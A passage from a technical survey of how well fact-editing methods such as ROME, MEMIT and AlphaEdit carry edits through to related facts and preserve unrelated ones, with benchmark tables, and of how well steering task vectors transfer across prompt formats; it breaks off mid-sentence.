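Later measurements show that editors struggle both to update the facts that follow from an edit and to leave other facts intact. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed took their new values, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit updated slightly more facts than average, at 66.8%, but also disrupted the most, at 71.2%. The disruption rate is a share of all the facts that should have stayed the same, including any the model already got wrong, so the rate among facts the model originally got right must be at least as high.

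Park and colleagues reported scores for each criterion separately, using 100 edits about popular subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Logical | Comp. I | Comp. II | Aliases | Preservation | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 22.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.7 |
| SUIT | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

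Here AlphaEdit seems poor at carrying an edit through to the facts that follow from it, but good at leaving other facts unchanged. A longer comparison by Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with AlphaEdit scoring 60.4% on logical generalization and only 33.2% on preservation.

Much of the difference probably comes from the test procedure. Park and colleagues tested single edits, whereas Huang and colleagues made 839 in succession, in batches of 10, so damage could build up. Huang and colleagues also gave every editor a set of related facts to change. The editor may therefore have directly inserted some of the consequences that the model got right, which would raise the score for logical generalization.

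Results also depend on which edits are scored. The longer comparison counts every requested edit, while Park and Jo, who also used RippleEdits, counted only edits that passed a check. Because this scores each method on a different subset of edits, they did not draw strong conclusions from most of the criteria. A method that succeeds only on easy facts could appear to carry its edits through to their consequences better than one that succeeds on nearly all facts.

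Combining criteria can hide a complete failure. *ChainEdit* (2025) merges the two kinds of compositionality into one reasoning score, and Huang and colleagues follow it. AlphaEdit scored 48.2% on one kind and 0% on the other, but the average of about 24% would not show that it failed every question of one kind.

Park and Jo found perfect preservation scores in every condition they tested, but these scores are weak evidence that the edits did no harm. The benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two popular edits, and under the original rules a model passes if it names any one of the remaining right answers.

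Part of the variation comes from the facts themselves. Huang and colleagues compared the keys of related facts with the edited fact's key. Changes spread best when the keys were moderately similar, and less well when the keys were very similar but the facts needed different new answers. Disruption rose with similarity, as one would expect from leakage in ROME's update. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't vary the similarity themselves.

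### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edits with questions that combine two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Watt's employer in the database is the University of Glasgow, so the answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

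The benchmark has 9,218 such cases with false facts and 1,868 with real changes. GPT-J could recall every unedited fact in the chains, so missing background knowledge can't explain its failures. The table shows its percentage accuracy on 3,000 of the cases with false facts. Each case has three wordings and counts as correct if the model answers any one of them correctly.

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | With reasoning written out |
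|---|---|---|---|
| None (old answers) | n/a | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT inserted almost every fact, but the model could rarely use the new facts in a chain of reasoning. Having the model write out its reasoning improved accuracy most with ROME, but only to half that of the unedited model.

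*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies a likely reason why edits fail to carry through. In one example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

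They examined how GPT-J handled two-step questions of this kind by checking which words its activations favoured at the last token of the prompt. Information about the unnamed subject (here, Spain) peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the unnamed subject in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely. A similar test on the feed-forward layers pointed to layers 17 to 21. Questions that named the subject showed no such peak before the answer.

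ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, and the new value takes effect when the key for "Spain" arises there. The question about Picasso doesn't contain the word "Spain", so the key doesn't arise at that layer. The model identifies the country as Spain only after layer 6, so it looks up the capital in later layers, whose weights still hold "Madrid". Writing out the reasoning may have helped because it puts "Spain" into the text, where the early layers can process it. Zhang and colleagues propose a further edit to the deeper layers, computed from two-step prompts, and report that it substantially improves multi-step accuracy.

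The same mechanism could explain the zeros for compositionality II, where the edited fact is always the second step. Detecting this requires testing the two positions separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does, with 240 questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. It also tests each step on its own, which helps distinguish a failed edit from a failure to combine facts.

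### When the edited answer itself fails

Tests of what follows from an edit usually assume that the model can give the edited answer itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that whether it can often depends on how the question is asked. They took questions that models had got wrong in three standard question-answering datasets, edited in the right answers and asked again. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, whereas editing studies usually report roughly 96%.

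The new questions account for only a small part of this. Under the ordinary test, the average across models and editors was also low on older benchmarks, at 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. GRACE and WISE store their edits in modules added to the model. All figures are percentages.

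| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The usual test gives the model the correct preceding tokens each time it predicts the next token of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing, so an early mistake can't lead to further ones. The test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches. Removing the cut-off caused the largest drop in scores for ROME, MEMIT and WISE. The edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. One correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st, but continued "ends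 at noon on April 2nd".

After 1,000 edits made one at a time, a form of fine-tuning still averaged 40.5% across the models, while the other methods averaged about 3%. None of these questions required the model to work out what followed from an edit. Therefore, if the check for success was too lenient, a good ripple-effect score among successful edits may be weak evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use.

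An edited model's recall of a new fact can also depend on the text that preceded the fact in training. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on whole passages. The models recalled facts from later in a passage much less well than facts from the beginning, with one measure of answer quality falling by up to 56%. When the researchers put the preceding text before the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

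Their explanation is that training on a passage links each fact to everything before it. If a passage gives Messi's date of birth and then mentions that he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may learn to recall the win only after reading his date of birth. They prove that a single training step can have this effect in a simplified transformer. The model then predicts the new answer when the relevant word appears with an incidental one, but not when it appears alone. Training on separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but harmed recall of earlier ones, possibly because it left pronouns without their antecedents.

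### What should follow from a false fact

Some of these tests assume a correct answer that may not exist. Hase and co-authors argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that what should follow from a counterfactual is often undefined. Cohen and colleagues mention the related difficulty that nobody knows how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

One of their own examples shows the problem. The edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They explain how they generate test questions with the rule that siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. But in their example of relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same.

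Both are reasonable, because the edit creates a conflict between four statements:

1. Prince and Carminowe are siblings.
2. Siblings have the same mother.
3. Prince's mother is the woman the model already names.
4. Carminowe's mother is someone else.

The edit requires the model to accept the first statement. The model can then restore consistency by giving up any one of the other three, since the two men could be half-brothers or either could have a different mother. Logic doesn't determine which one to drop. Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision. People usually settle it with background knowledge about which statement is least certain, but a fact triple doesn't include that knowledge.

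When an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, Cohen and colleagues expect the language spoken in Rome to change. But if France had annexed the city last year, most Romans would still speak Italian. A model that answers "unknown" when asked about the language may be responding sensibly, though the benchmark counts that answer as wrong.

Real changes avoid much of this difficulty because one can check what actually happened, but editors still do badly on them. For the real updates in *MQuAKE*, Zhong and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT inserted every fact into GPT-J, yet the model answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions correctly. Unclear counterfactuals therefore can't explain most of the failures. Benchmarks that use false facts would still be better if they stated which background facts to hold fixed, or accepted more than one consistent answer.

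### Extending the reach of an edit

An editor who knows what should follow can insert the consequences too. *ChainEdit* uses logical rules to find related facts that need to change. Huang and colleagues go further by planning all the changes together, along with a list of facts to protect. For each fact i that should change, their method looks for a new value vᵢ that minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

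As in ROME, W is the layer's weight matrix and kᵢ is the fact's key. The first term makes the new answer oᵢ* likely. The second keeps each value close to the old one, especially when dᵢ is high, meaning the key resembles a protected fact's key. The third keeps the values of facts with similar keys, for which sᵢⱼ is large, from moving far apart. α and β set the strength of these two penalties. If the resulting values still don't produce the intended answers, the method doesn't make the edit.

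The table gives percentages for GPT-J on the 839 RippleEdits requests, including those the method refused.

| Criterion | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with rule chains | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 60.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| Compositionality (both kinds) | 43.5 | 48.2 | 55.3 |
| Subject aliasing | 62.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Relation specificity | 43.6 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| Preservation | 33.2 | 43.8 | 60.1 |

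Joint planning succeeded on the edited fact itself 96.3% of the time, and AlphaEdit 99.1%. Rule chains barely improved logical generalization here, but plain AlphaEdit also received related facts to edit, so the benefit of rule chains may be larger than the table shows. Both approaches need a reliable list of what should change. The researchers audited 200 requests from each of three benchmarks and found that 89.7% of the lists were valid and free of conflicts.

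Fine-tuning can also extend an edit to paraphrases if the training data are varied enough. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits and measured the training error only on the answers. Adding 15 versions of each prompt, with random text in front, raised the paraphrase score from 62.1% to 92.5%. Adding 20 unedited facts per edit then raised the neighbourhood score from 38.0% to 72.0%. These scores are close to MEMIT's, but they don't measure whether the model also updates facts that follow from the edit. The edited model also wrote much more repetitive text until the researchers added ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data.

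The evidence on whether edits carry through to their consequences is mixed. Capped fine-tuning was the worst editor in the original *MQuAKE* test, but Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B scored 71.7 on the benchmark, against 42.0 for ROME and 40.2 for AlphaEdit. They attribute this to training on complete statements instead of isolated answers. Their own method, COIN, scored 75.9. It trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the full passage, so that recall of a fact depends less on distant text. Paraphrasing whole passages made recall worse in their experiments.

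Another option is to keep the new facts outside the weights. MeLLo, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, stores each edit as a sentence. The model splits a question into steps, drafts an answer to each, and corrects the answer if a retrieved sentence contradicts it. With edits for one question at a time, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the multi-step questions about false facts using MeLLo, compared with 11.8% using MEMIT and written-out reasoning. With edits for 3,000 questions at once, these scores fell to 14.2% and 5.4%. GPT-3.5, a larger model, scored 30.9% using MeLLo with the same 3,000-question set of edits, and 85.5% on questions about real changes with all 1,868 updates stored.

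Some newer models have a built-in memory, from which they look up a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens and add the result to their computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits this memory. It generates several wordings of a fact, finds the token sequences they use and changes only the vectors for those sequences, making smaller changes to vectors that many texts share. On CounterFact it scored 97.0% on new wordings, against 67.1% for the next best method, and left 85.2% of neighbouring answers correct. On *MQuAKE*, when models wrote out their reasoning, its accuracy was nearly three times that of the strongest alternative. The method can't be applied to models such as GPT-J or Llama 3, which don't have this kind of memory.

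## Checking whether a fact edit leaves other answers alone

An edit can also change answers that have nothing to do with the new fact. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are then about other native speakers of French, such as the philosopher Montesquieu, and the model should still rate "French" as more probable than "English" for them. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT score almost as well as the unedited model on this test, though it is easier than it looks.

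### Why the usual test is easy

The neighbourhood prompts never mention Darrieux. A weight edit has its full effect only when the model computes her key, so it affects a prompt about Montesquieu only to the extent that the keys overlap. The score also compares just two answers, so a model that now answers "Latin" for Montesquieu still passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

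A failed edit can also pass this check, because a model that hasn't changed keeps its old answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with the NSE editor. The neighbourhood score was 86.1, close to the unedited model's 89.7, but the paraphrase score was only 44.4. When they combined NSE with their method, REVIVE, the paraphrase score rose to 92.3 and the neighbourhood score fell to 65.7.

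Tests that count correct answers can also miss damage, because an edit may correct some answers while spoiling others. On zsRE, Cai and colleagues found that several editors raised specificity above the unedited model's 41.6%, one of them to 49.9%, which means the edits had made some wrong answers right. Park and Jo recommend comparing the score with the one before editing, but the two kinds of change can still cancel out. It is safer to use only questions the model answered correctly before the edit and count how many it still gets right.

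The result also depends on how many tokens of each answer are compared. Park and colleagues compared GPT-J's responses to unrelated zsRE questions before and after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. The first two tokens stayed the same in 94.1% of responses, but the first four stayed the same in only 41.6%, so comparing only two tokens would have missed most of the changes.

### Mentioning the edited subject

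In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues made the test harder by stating the edit before each neighbourhood prompt. Their version, CounterFact+, puts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before "The native language of Montesquieu is", which the model should still complete with "French". The table gives neighbourhood scores in per cent, with one edit at a time.

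| Editor | GPT-J, usual test | GPT-J, CounterFact+ | GPT-2 XL, usual test | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 | 78 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 79 | 54 | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 77 | 32 |

Editing does not explain the whole drop. The unedited GPT-J also lost 20 points, probably because the added sentence contains "English" and models tend to repeat recent words. ROME lost 46 points and MEMIT 42, so a little over half of each drop is in excess of what the unedited model lost. Capped fine-tuning did best on the harder test, perhaps because its edits are weaker, as its low paraphrase score suggests.

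A cleaner test would mention Darrieux without naming a language. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give one example of such a test but don't report a rate over many prompts. After ROME edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". This is probably because the subject's name triggers the whole update, which attention can then carry into an unrelated question.

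The same edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect. The researchers therefore also measured how far an edit shifts the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

P(w) is the unedited model's probability that the next token is w, and P\*(w) is the edited model's. The sum is zero if the edit changes nothing. On GPT-J, stating the edit first made the sum about 5 times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for capped fine-tuning.

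### Negating the question

After an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model shouldn't complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with nine editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET, EMMET, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They also made the edits in negated form, training the model to say that her mother tongue "is not English", and tested each kind of edit with both affirmative and negated queries.

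The table shows the percentage of answers from MEMIT-edited models that exactly matched the edit target ("English" in the example). The target is the right answer in the first and third columns of figures and wrong in the other two.

| Model and dataset | Plain edit, plain query | Plain edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, plain query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
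| Llama 3, zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 |

In the first row, Llama 3 gave the target on 98.2% of plain queries. It also gave the target on 69.4% of negated queries, where the target is wrong, so adding "not" lowered the rate by only 28.8 percentage points. The other eight editors did about as badly on this dataset, with rates of 66.9% to 76.7% on negated queries. After an edit stating that the answer was not the target, Llama 3 still gave the target on 81.5% of plain queries.

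### Whether edits ignore the words in between

Liu and colleagues suggest that an edit ties the subject to the target and largely ignores the words between them. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier output the attacker's chosen label. An editing method similarly searches for a small change that makes the model output "English", and nothing in the search limits when the model gives that answer.

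ROME's design partly supports this explanation. The model computes the key at "Darrieux" before it reads "not", so the new value enters the residual stream in full for both queries, and only later processing can adjust for "not". But the same is true of facts the model learned in training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A model may predict edited facts more strongly than facts it learned in training. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in training, 0.77 to facts inserted with MEMIT, and 0.99 to facts inserted with EMMET. Such a strong push towards the target might outweigh the effect of "not", though neither paper tests this.

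The results on Wiki-Counterfact don't fit the explanation well. If edits ignored the words in between, "not" should make little difference on any dataset. Yet Llama 3 gave the target on at most 8.2% of this dataset's negated queries with any of the nine editors. Liu and colleagues say that wrong answers are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact than on the other datasets, but their figures for negated queries show the opposite.

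The low rates also depend on the scoring. Under the usual rule, which requires only that the target be more probable than the old answer, MEMIT's rate on these negated queries was 80.3%. So "not" usually kept the model from answering with the target, but the target was still more probable than the old answer. The edit's wording seems to matter less than the query's, because negated edits still produced the target on 43.6% of plain queries.

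The study has several useful controls, including the negated edits and the two scoring rules, but it doesn't report how unedited models respond to the negated queries. Two comparisons would help:

- **The target before editing.** An unedited model might already complete "is not" with "English", which would be correct. Some of the 69.4% may therefore not come from the edit.
- **The old answer before editing.** If an unedited model often completes "is not" with "French", it handles negation badly even for facts it learned in training. The edited fact would then behave like any other stored fact.

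Some evidence suggests that unedited models struggle with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they misjudge negated statements when checking text for false claims. In the same paper, inserting negated facts with AlphaEdit helped slightly but didn't solve the problem. Checking a statement is a different task from completing one, so these results can't replace the missing comparisons.

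### Asking whether the new fact is true

Liu and colleagues also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. This tests whether the edit changes another answer that it should change. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements true. Llama 3 scored higher on both measures, at 98.2% and 64.6%, but on MQuAKE it judged only 32.8% of the statements true.

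They excluded statements that the model called true both before and after editing, so an edit couldn't get credit for them. They also excluded statements for which the unedited model answered neither "true" nor "false". But "true" was the right answer for every statement, so a model that called everything true would get a perfect score. This may explain why Qwen2.5, edited with EMMET on MQuAKE, gave the new answer only 38.2% of the time but judged 74.1% of the statements true. Adding statements that should be false after the edit would help detect a model that tends to answer "true" regardless.

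A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the edit relied on a shortcut. It could also come from a conflict between the edited fact, that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model's stored information that she is a French film star. The test can't distinguish this kind of conflict from an edit that works only when the model has to complete a sentence.

### Other facts about the same subject

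Facts about the edited subject are at greater risk than facts about its neighbours. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a formula for the disturbance after n edits of the ROME type. According to that paper, the output for an unedited fact j shifts by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{(C^{-1}k_i)^\top k_j}{(C^{-1}k_i)^\top k_i}$$

Here δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to the value for its own key kᵢ, and kⱼ is the key of fact j. In the earlier worked example, p was 0.2 for the key (0.6, 0.8). For another fact about the same subject, p is close to 1 because the keys are nearly identical.

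This causes trouble when an editor wants to change two facts about one person, such as Darrieux's mother tongue and her place of birth. With ROME, the second edit replaces the value that the first one stored. The new value may happen to preserve the first edit, but nothing in the method requires it to. If MEMIT makes both edits in one batch, it has to find weights that return two different values, v₁ and v₂, for what is nearly the same key. If the keys are identical, its error on the two edits is

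$$\lVert Wk - v_1\rVert^2 + \lVert Wk - v_2\rVert^2 = 2\left\lVert Wk - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on W, so the best fit to these two edits is the average of the two values. The average contains only half of each intended change, which may be too little for either edit to succeed.

Neighbourhood prompts can't detect changes to other facts about the edited subject because they are about other subjects. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) similarly criticises editing research for usually changing one relation of a subject and then moving on to another subject, and proposes editing several relations of the same subject together. Unlike neighbourhood prompts, RippleEdits includes questions about other facts about the edited subject.

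### Damage that builds up over many edits

The formula also shows how small disturbances can add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output by 0.01 units. After 10,000 edits, the total shift is about 1 unit if the shifts are in random directions, but 100 units if they are all in the same direction.

Repeated editing also makes the edited weights larger. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET. The norm of each edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) always rose, and performance on general language tests fell. Ordinary fine-tuning also increases the norm, so larger weights aren't harmful in themselves. But fine-tuning can enlarge all the layers together, while these editors enlarge a few and leave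 the rest unchanged.

This imbalance matters because the residual stream is a running sum. If one layer's output grows much longer than the others, the sum points more and more in that layer's direction. In the paper on edited facts' probabilities, Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits. The norm of the edited matrices had doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. Layer 8's share of the total length of all the layers' outputs rose from about 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together supplied 85% of the total.

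They argue that edits succeed partly because this growth lets the edited layers override the others. It would also explain the loss of general ability, which depends on what the other layers contribute. An experiment supports this, since the models kept their general ability for much longer with a penalty on changes to the weights.

Zhang and colleagues studied which parts of the weights the edits disturb. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of mappings, each from one input direction to one output direction. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover 62.6% of the model's performance on general language tests. Random changes to the strongest mappings also did the most damage. During a sequence of 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions gradually rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the original ones, while the model's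 general ability collapsed.

### How far newer methods prevent the damage

In tests on Llama 2 7B, *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found a sharp loss of general ability after only 10 edits with MEND, an early editor. The paper's method, PRUNE, limits how much the edits can make the weight matrix amplify small changes. With PRUNE, a model edited using MEMIT stayed close to its original performance through 100 edits.

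More recent methods last for thousands of edits. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 collapsed completely after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit, and after 3,000 with MEMIT. Their method, REVIVE, can be added to either editor. It removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the strongest directions:

$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>m}\sum_{j>m} (u_i^\top\,\Delta W\,v_j)\,u_i v_j^\top$$

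ΔW is the editor's intended update. The output directions uᵢ and input directions vⱼ are numbered from strongest to weakest, and REVIVE protects the first m of each. With REVIVE, edited Llama 3 models kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits. REVIVE also limited weight growth. In one layer of GPT-J, the weight norm rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163 with REVIVE.

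Gupta and colleagues propose ENCORE, which changes MEMIT in two ways. It stops optimizing the new value as soon as the new answer is the model's top prediction for every prompt used in the search, and it adds the penalty on changes to the weights. The researchers report no noticeable loss of general ability after 10,000 edits. The table compares CounterFact scores for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. The two papers' MEMIT scores differ, so each method is best compared with the baseline from the same paper.

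| Paper and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues: MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues: MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues: AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues: ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

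Both methods rescue most of the edits, but their neighbourhood scores are only about 60. Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score 50, so the edited models have lost much of their ability to distinguish neighbouring facts from the edited one.

Tests of general ability can miss damage to neighbouring answers. Park and colleagues' 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B spoiled more than two thirds of those answers but lowered the average score on six general tests only from 63.4 to 62.2.

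The number of separate updates also matters, even when the number of facts stays the same. In the same experiments, MEMIT reached 76.2% efficacy when it made the 1,000 edits in batches of 100. In batches of 10, or one at a time, both its efficacy and its specificity fell to zero. SUIT still preserved 71.9% of neighbouring answers when it made the edits one at a time. Anyone who expects to update a model one fact at a time should test the editing method that way, because results from large batches may greatly overstate how well it works.

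EngramEdit, which edits a model's built-in memory instead of its feed-forward weights, also limits the damage to other answers. Cai and colleagues found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits, specificity was less than two points below the unedited model's 86.8%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests. It declined most on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning. Cai and colleagues suggest that the two sentences can use different memory entries, so an edit may change how the model represents one but not the other.

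## Checking whether a task vector works in new formats, languages and models

A function vector for antonyms isn't much use if it works only on prompts similar to the ones it came from. The evidence on whether task vectors carry over to other wordings, answer formats and languages can seem contradictory. Some task vectors lose little accuracy when the wording changes, but two vectors for the same task can point in almost unrelated directions if one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

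### Rewording the prompt

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates. The antonym templates included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf extracted a vector with one template and applied it to prompts in another, which gives 56 ordered pairs of templates per task in each model and 4,032 in total.

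Nadaf calls these function vectors, but they aren't sums of attention-head outputs. Each is a difference between two averages of the residual stream at the last token:

$$v_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell \mid \text{with examples}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell \mid \text{without examples}\big]$$

Here t is the task, k the template and ℓ the layer. Both averages use the same template.

Changing the template usually reduced performance only slightly. On base Llama, performance on the tasks that worked best (plurals, antonyms and past tenses) fell by less than 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for translation from English to Spanish. On Gemma, performance on plurals fell by less than half a point. Moving to a different style of template, such as from a question to a function call, reduced performance no more than moving to another template of the same style.

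Some tasks failed even when the template stayed the same. Across the six models, scores were 82 to 98% for forming past tenses, but only 3 to 39% for spelling a word backwards and 5 to 20% for rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment.

Averages over templates also hide large differences. On base Llama, antonym vectors worked 92% of the time with "Given the word X, the antonym is" and 10% of the time with "X has the opposite meaning of". Plural vectors scored 100% with six of the templates but 16% with "X in plural form is". In these tests, each vector was applied to the same wording it came from, so the wording can greatly affect the success rate even when applying a vector to a different wording lowers it little further on average.

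The scores are somewhat optimistic, because Nadaf reports the best result over a range of layers and strengths. The reported number of runs implies about 128 combinations for each pair of templates. If a vector's true accuracy were 10% at every setting, the best of 128 independent 50-word tests would score about 22% on average. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, and it can't explain scores near 100%. But it matters for weak tasks, because Nadaf counts a task as steerable if it scores 10% or more.

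Steering can also raise average accuracy while making results worse on some examples. Across Nadaf's models, average accuracy fell below the unsteered level in at most 1% of cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work on other steering vectors that had a strong effect on some examples but no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on others. Minor rewording often made those vectors less effective.

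### Changing the answer format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* varied the prompts much more. It covered seven concepts, including antonyms, translation and past tense, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion.

Function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Prompt format affected the vectors more than the concept did. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90.

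To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one concept, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a new word. Without an added vector, the models tended to translate the new word. The researchers then added a vector for the first concept and measured which answers became more likely. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability from an antonym vector, in percentage points.

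| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore produced an antonym, but in the wrong language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly reproduced the bracket that comes before an answer's letter. In the larger models, vectors from French prompts made French answers more likely across the concepts. This effect was negligible in the smaller models.

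### Concept vectors

The concept vectors in the last column sum the outputs of the heads that respond most consistently to a concept, instead of those with the largest causal effect. Each head's consistency score is a rank correlation over all pairs of prompts p and q:

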